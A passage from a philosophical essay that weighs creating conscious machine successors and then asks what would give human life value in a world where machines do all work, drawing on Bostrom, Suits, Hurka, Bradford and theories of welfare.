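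Imperfect research could also help. If it gave the right answer 90% of the time, waiting would be worth 1.85*h*. But if it were right less than two thirds of the time, it would not help, because replacement would have the higher expected value even after a negative result. People who think we could never learn anything about machine consciousness therefore have little reason to wait, but their view seems too pessimistic, since even a modest improvement in our understanding of animal brains might rule out some theories.

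Humanity could also die out while it waits. If extinction would leave nothing of value, waiting for perfect research is better than replacing ourselves now as long as the risk of extinction in the meantime is below 25%. We could reduce the loss by creating a few successors now and living alongside them. This would combine Shiller's hope for better-off successors with Lavazza and Vilaça's idea of using successors as insurance against extinction.

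Even creating machines that may be conscious might be hard to undo. Suppose we create a billion of them and later decide that we need the resources they use for people. If each has a 10% chance of being conscious, switching them all off would kill 100 million conscious beings in expectation. A thousand machines would be nearly as useful for research, and we could keep them running even if we changed our minds.

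## A world in which human effort is no longer needed

Humans could let machines do all the work without giving up the planet to them. Suppose our descendants are healthy, conscious and free, with wonderful music to listen to and friends who really exist, but machines can do everything better than they can. If these people did nothing all day, nothing would go wrong. Anyone who thinks a good future needs only people to appreciate it should be satisfied with this one. Many people find it disappointing, perhaps because they want their lives to make a difference.

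### From plenty to redundancy

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) describes a "post-instrumental" world, in which human effort is no longer needed for any practical purpose. Bostrom assumes that people have developed superintelligent AI safely and use it well, so that he can ask what the point of human existence would then be.

A world without scarcity is less extreme than one where no human effort is needed at all. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes it as a world where AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost. People there don't need jobs, but they still have to practise the piano if they want to play it, and sit up with their sick children. Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks a culture of leisure could deal with it by teaching people to enjoy things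 like art, sport, nature and conversation.

In a post-instrumental world, even private efforts such as exercise, study and parenting lose their practical point. Bostrom calls this "deep redundancy". Tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and AI could put new knowledge straight into their brains. Bostrom explains in Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025) that transferring knowledge this way would mean reading billions or trillions of synapses, working out what they encode, and changing them without disturbing the person's other knowledge or personality. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could do it. Machines might also bring up children better than parents can. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, quotes Bostrom's suggestion that parents who raised their child themselves might be "slightly harming" the child.

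So far, people have used only part of their growing wealth to work less. According to The Economist, average weekly working hours in rich countries have fallen from more than 60 in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40, although John Maynard Keynes had predicted 15. These figures are weak evidence of how people would cope with nothing but leisure. The Economist suggests looking at aristocrats, monks, athletes and the retired, but they are imperfect models. For example, a retired nurse can look back on the patients she helped, and her daughter may need her to look after the grandchildren.

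### What would be left

Bostrom describes five kinds of good that could survive if human effort were no longer needed. According to Cuthbertson, he calls them "five rings of defence". In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress. With better technology, someone could walk through the woods at sunrise and feel as happy as she did when her first child was born.

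Pleasure can also come with what Bostrom calls "experience texture", as when someone enjoys contemplating something beautiful or understanding something true. This is close to what Moore meant by appreciation. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of readers who acquire a great critic's refinement and spend eternity with great books. They might eventually run out of profound truths, but Bostrom points out that some enjoyments are renewable. A woman's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on her 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier.

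People could also do things for their own sake, such as walking a dog. If they wanted a goal, they could invent one, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into eighteen holes using only clubs. Using only clubs is part of the goal, so it doesn't matter that a machine could put the ball in the hole more easily.

Some purposes come from ties to other people and to traditions. If you want your friend to be happy, and she wants you to write her wedding speech yourself, a machine's speech won't give her what she wants, even if it is better. A community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have kept up the tradition. Bostrom thinks many such "quiet values" are hard to notice now because urgent needs take up our attention.

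Robin Hanson objects on his blog Overcoming Bias that Bostrom is asking what people much like himself would want. The book says little about honour, victory over enemies or having countless descendants, all of which have mattered a great deal to other cultures. Hanson also expects values to change at least as much as technology. Arena Magazine similarly complains that Bostrom considers only humans, though a world with such technology would mostly contain other kinds of minds. Both criticisms make Bostrom's list a poor forecast. They do less damage to it as a list of things that would make a life good, since a good thing is still good if people stop wanting it. (Desire theorists, of course, would disagree.)

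### Nothing to do but play games

The philosopher Bernard Suits went further in *The Grasshopper* (1978), arguing that people in a utopia would spend their time playing games, and that playing games is therefore the supreme good. His hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ant works.

Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Thomas Hurka explains the three parts of the full definition. The player has a goal that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it. And the player willingly accepts the rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would rather have the machine.

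In Suits's utopia, people can order houses by telepathy, but one character builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill. He willingly gives up the easiest way of getting a house for the sake of the activity, so his carpentry has become a game. Cooking would also become a game if perfect meals were always available, as would mathematics if anyone could ask for the proof.

This is a good account of what would happen to work, but it doesn't show that games are the supreme good. A retired surgeon may spend her days on crosswords, but that doesn't make crosswords better than surgery. Utopia would also include activities that aren't games, such as listening to a friend or looking at a valley, which need not involve any unnecessary obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philosophy of Sport* lists Hurka as a supporter of Suits's "Utopian thesis", but in *Games and the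 Good* he accepts only that games are one good among several.

Suits himself was uneasy about his utopia. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* describes it as a vision that collapses almost as soon as Suits imagines it. The grasshopper fears that most people could not bear thinking of their lives as only games, and would persuade themselves that somebody really needed the houses. They would then be happier, but only because of a false belief, like the people in Nozick's machine.

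Some evidence suggests that people can enjoy a game without being the best at it. The Economist notes that interest in chess has grown since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But most chess players also have jobs or families, so this shows only that people can still enjoy chess when machines play it better, not that they would be content with chess alone.

Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. Suppose a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she could lift in two years. The few people with the best genes would compete over who followed the perfect regimen most strictly, which doesn't sound very exciting. Such predictions would spoil the suspense. But plenty of people run marathons knowing that they won't win and roughly how long they will take, and knowing this doesn't make the last six miles any easier.

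### Is chosen difficulty as good as necessary difficulty?

Since the goal of a game is trivial, any value in reaching it must come from how the player gets there. Hurka thinks it comes largely from difficulty, because difficulty distinguishes achievements from other successes. For example, starting a profitable business is an achievement, but tying a shoelace usually isn't.

Hurka measures this with a simple model. Every goal that someone reaches other than by luck is worth 1 unit, plus 1 for each other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose a carpenter builds a house by building a frame and a roof, each of which requires two smaller tasks. The four small tasks are worth 1 each, the frame and the roof 3 each, and the house 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated tasks would be worth only 7. If she orders the house by telepathy instead, she reaches one goal in one step, which is worth 1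 at most. If she agrees to use only hand tools, she regains the other 16 units, whether or not anyone needs a house.

In her book *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford also makes difficulty essential. On her account, an achievement is a difficult process through which a person competently brings about a product, together with that product. But Bradford measures difficulty by effort, while Hurka's model uses complexity. The two measures give different results if people can download skills. Someone who acquires a virtuoso's technique overnight can play a very complex sonata the next morning without much effort. She rates highly on Hurka's model, but on Bradford's account she may have achieved less than a beginner who struggles through a folk song. People who value effort therefore have a reason to refuse the download, just as mountaineers have a reason to refuse a helicopter ride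 to the summit.

Neither measure distinguishes chosen difficulty from necessary difficulty. Suppose Hurka's farmer has a neighbour who owns a harvester but cuts his wheat by scythe because he enjoys the challenge. Their fields are the same size, both men are equally tired by evening, and people eat all the bread. The two achievements are equally difficult. Hurka would still value the neighbour's more, because the neighbour chose the work for its difficulty, while the farmer would have taken the easy way if he could. Hurka thinks it is a further good to choose a good activity for the very property that makes it good.

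But the farmer's wheat would have rotted without his work, whereas the harvester would have saved his neighbour's wheat anyway. Hurka accepts that a good result adds to the value of an activity, and one could extend this by counting only results that would not have happened otherwise. The farmer's work would then be more valuable than his neighbour's if saving the wheat counts for more than the neighbour's love of difficulty.

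Even so, the farmer would be delighted if someone gave him a harvester, and nobody would think it kind to keep it from him. So if difficulty has a special value when it is necessary, that doesn't seem to be a reason to keep it necessary.

John Tasioulas, in the other half of *Games and the Good*, thinks the main good in games is play, not achievement. This fits many games that aren't hard, such as tag, where children achieve very little but are plainly doing something worthwhile. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both goods. On that view, utopians could play their games badly and still get much of what games offer. In an essay for IEET, Danaher suggests that a life entirely of games would allow a kind of flourishing, though not the kind described in traditional accounts of the good life.

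### The spectator, the amateur and the composer

A direct way to test whether appreciation is enough is to compare three people who love music. A spectator listens to a perfect string quartet that machines composed and performed, and understands every bar. An amateur plays the cello part of the same quartet, badly, with three friends. A composer lived before such machines existed. When a flood killed forty people in her town, she wrote a requiem for them that nobody else there could have written, and it comforted the mourners. Suppose all three get the same amount of pleasure from music over their lives.

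| Theory of welfare | Who is best off? |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | All three are equally well off |
| Desire theory | Whoever has got most of what they want |
| Objective list theory | Probably the composer, if achievement is on the list |
| Hybrid theory | Probably the composer, if she also enjoyed or wanted what she achieved |

A hedonist has no reason to regret that the composer's kind of life has disappeared. If the spectator enjoyed his music slightly more than the composer enjoyed hers, he would be better off than she was.

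A desire theorist needs to know what the three people want. If the spectator only wants to listen, he may be as well off as the composer. If he longs for others to need his music, he will be frustrated, but utopian technology could remove the longing. The Economist mentions Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who gives himself new passions when he gets bored and ends up fascinated by table legs. On a simple desire theory, Peer's life goes well as long as he can satisfy that passion. Anyone who finds this absurd has to say that some desires are better than others, or that it matters how people came to have them.

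The objective list theorist can explain why the composer's life seems best, but her ranking of the other two is less certain. The amateur achieves something small and makes it with his friends, while the spectator may understand the quartet much more deeply. If understanding counts for more than playing, the spectator is better off, though the amateur may be better off if friendship is also on the list. A hybrid theorist would agree, unless the composer hated every minute of her work and wanted a different career. In that case, the hybrid theorist would say that writing the requiem did her little good.

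Bostrom suggests that the rich experiences available in utopia might make up for a loss of meaning. Hammerton criticises him for not explaining how to weigh one against the other. Without that explanation, we can't tell whether utopians would be better off overall. The criticism is fair, though nobody else has a generally accepted way of weighing these goods either.

Some philosophers think the spectator's life would lack meaning, however pleasant it was. According to Hammerton, Thaddeus Metz's theory requires a meaningful life to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Wolf also requires active engagement, which would count against someone who only listens. Bostrom replies that people can orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, which utopia would make easier, and asks why that isn't enough. He develops a theory of meaning on which it could be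 enough. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals.

Moore would probably agree with Bostrom, at least about how good the outcome is. The quartet is real and beautiful, and the spectator responds to it fittingly. Whether a human or a machine wrote it seems to matter only as a cause of the music.

But when we admire a requiem, we partly admire what its composer did. The mourners heard their neighbour trying to say something about forty people she had known. If the spectator's quartet comes from a machine that meant nothing by it, he can appreciate it only as he would a sunset, for its qualities and not for what anyone meant by it. A world of such spectators could contain plenty of appreciation and still lack this kind, unless some people went on writing music. Their music might be worse than the machines', but listeners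 could still appreciate what a person had tried to say in it.

### A need that only one person can meet

Utopia could do without floods even if the composer's life was better because her town needed her. Suppose her usefulness added 20 units to the value of her life, and the flood took away 1,000 units from everyone else's lives in total. The town would have been far better off without the flood, even though it would have had no requiem. So we can believe that it is good for a person to be needed and still want to abolish most needs, because the loss, though real, is well worth accepting.

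Bostrom hopes to avoid some of this loss by having people give one another purposes. In Alexander's example, one person commits to being sad unless another climbs Everest, to give the climber someone to save. Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky". The trouble seems to be that one person creates a problem only to give another the purpose of solving it.

Not every need in utopia would be like this. A grandmother might want her grandson to visit because she misses him, not to give him something to do. A machine that was funnier and never late would still not be her grandson. In his conversation with Bi, Bostrom says relationships are among the more plausible places to find purpose at technological maturity. He thinks something of value might be lost if a robot replaced a parent, even if nobody noticed, because the existing relationship would have ended.

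This casts doubt on the idea that parents would harm their children by bringing them up themselves. A machine may be better at teaching and changing nappies, but it can't provide any benefit a child gets from having her own father around. If the machine handled the fevers and the father told the bedtime stories, he would still be useful without having to be better at anything.

If minds become as easy to alter as Bostrom supposes, though, the grandmother could stop missing her grandson whenever she liked. Her need would then continue only because she let it, but that wouldn't make it artificial. She might keep it because missing him is part of loving him, and he would have as much reason to visit as before.

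Other people might want real danger or hardship. Alexander's favourite idea in the book is zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse can't call on a machine to rescue her. She chose to enter the zone, but once she is in the crevasse, she needs to climb out as much as anyone would today. Alexander asks what should happen if she changes her mind and begs for help. He also wonders whether the utopians might have their own Amish, who go hungry if the corn doesn't grow. Adults could presumably choose such a life, but bringing up children in it would be harder to justify, because they would go hungry too without having chosen it.
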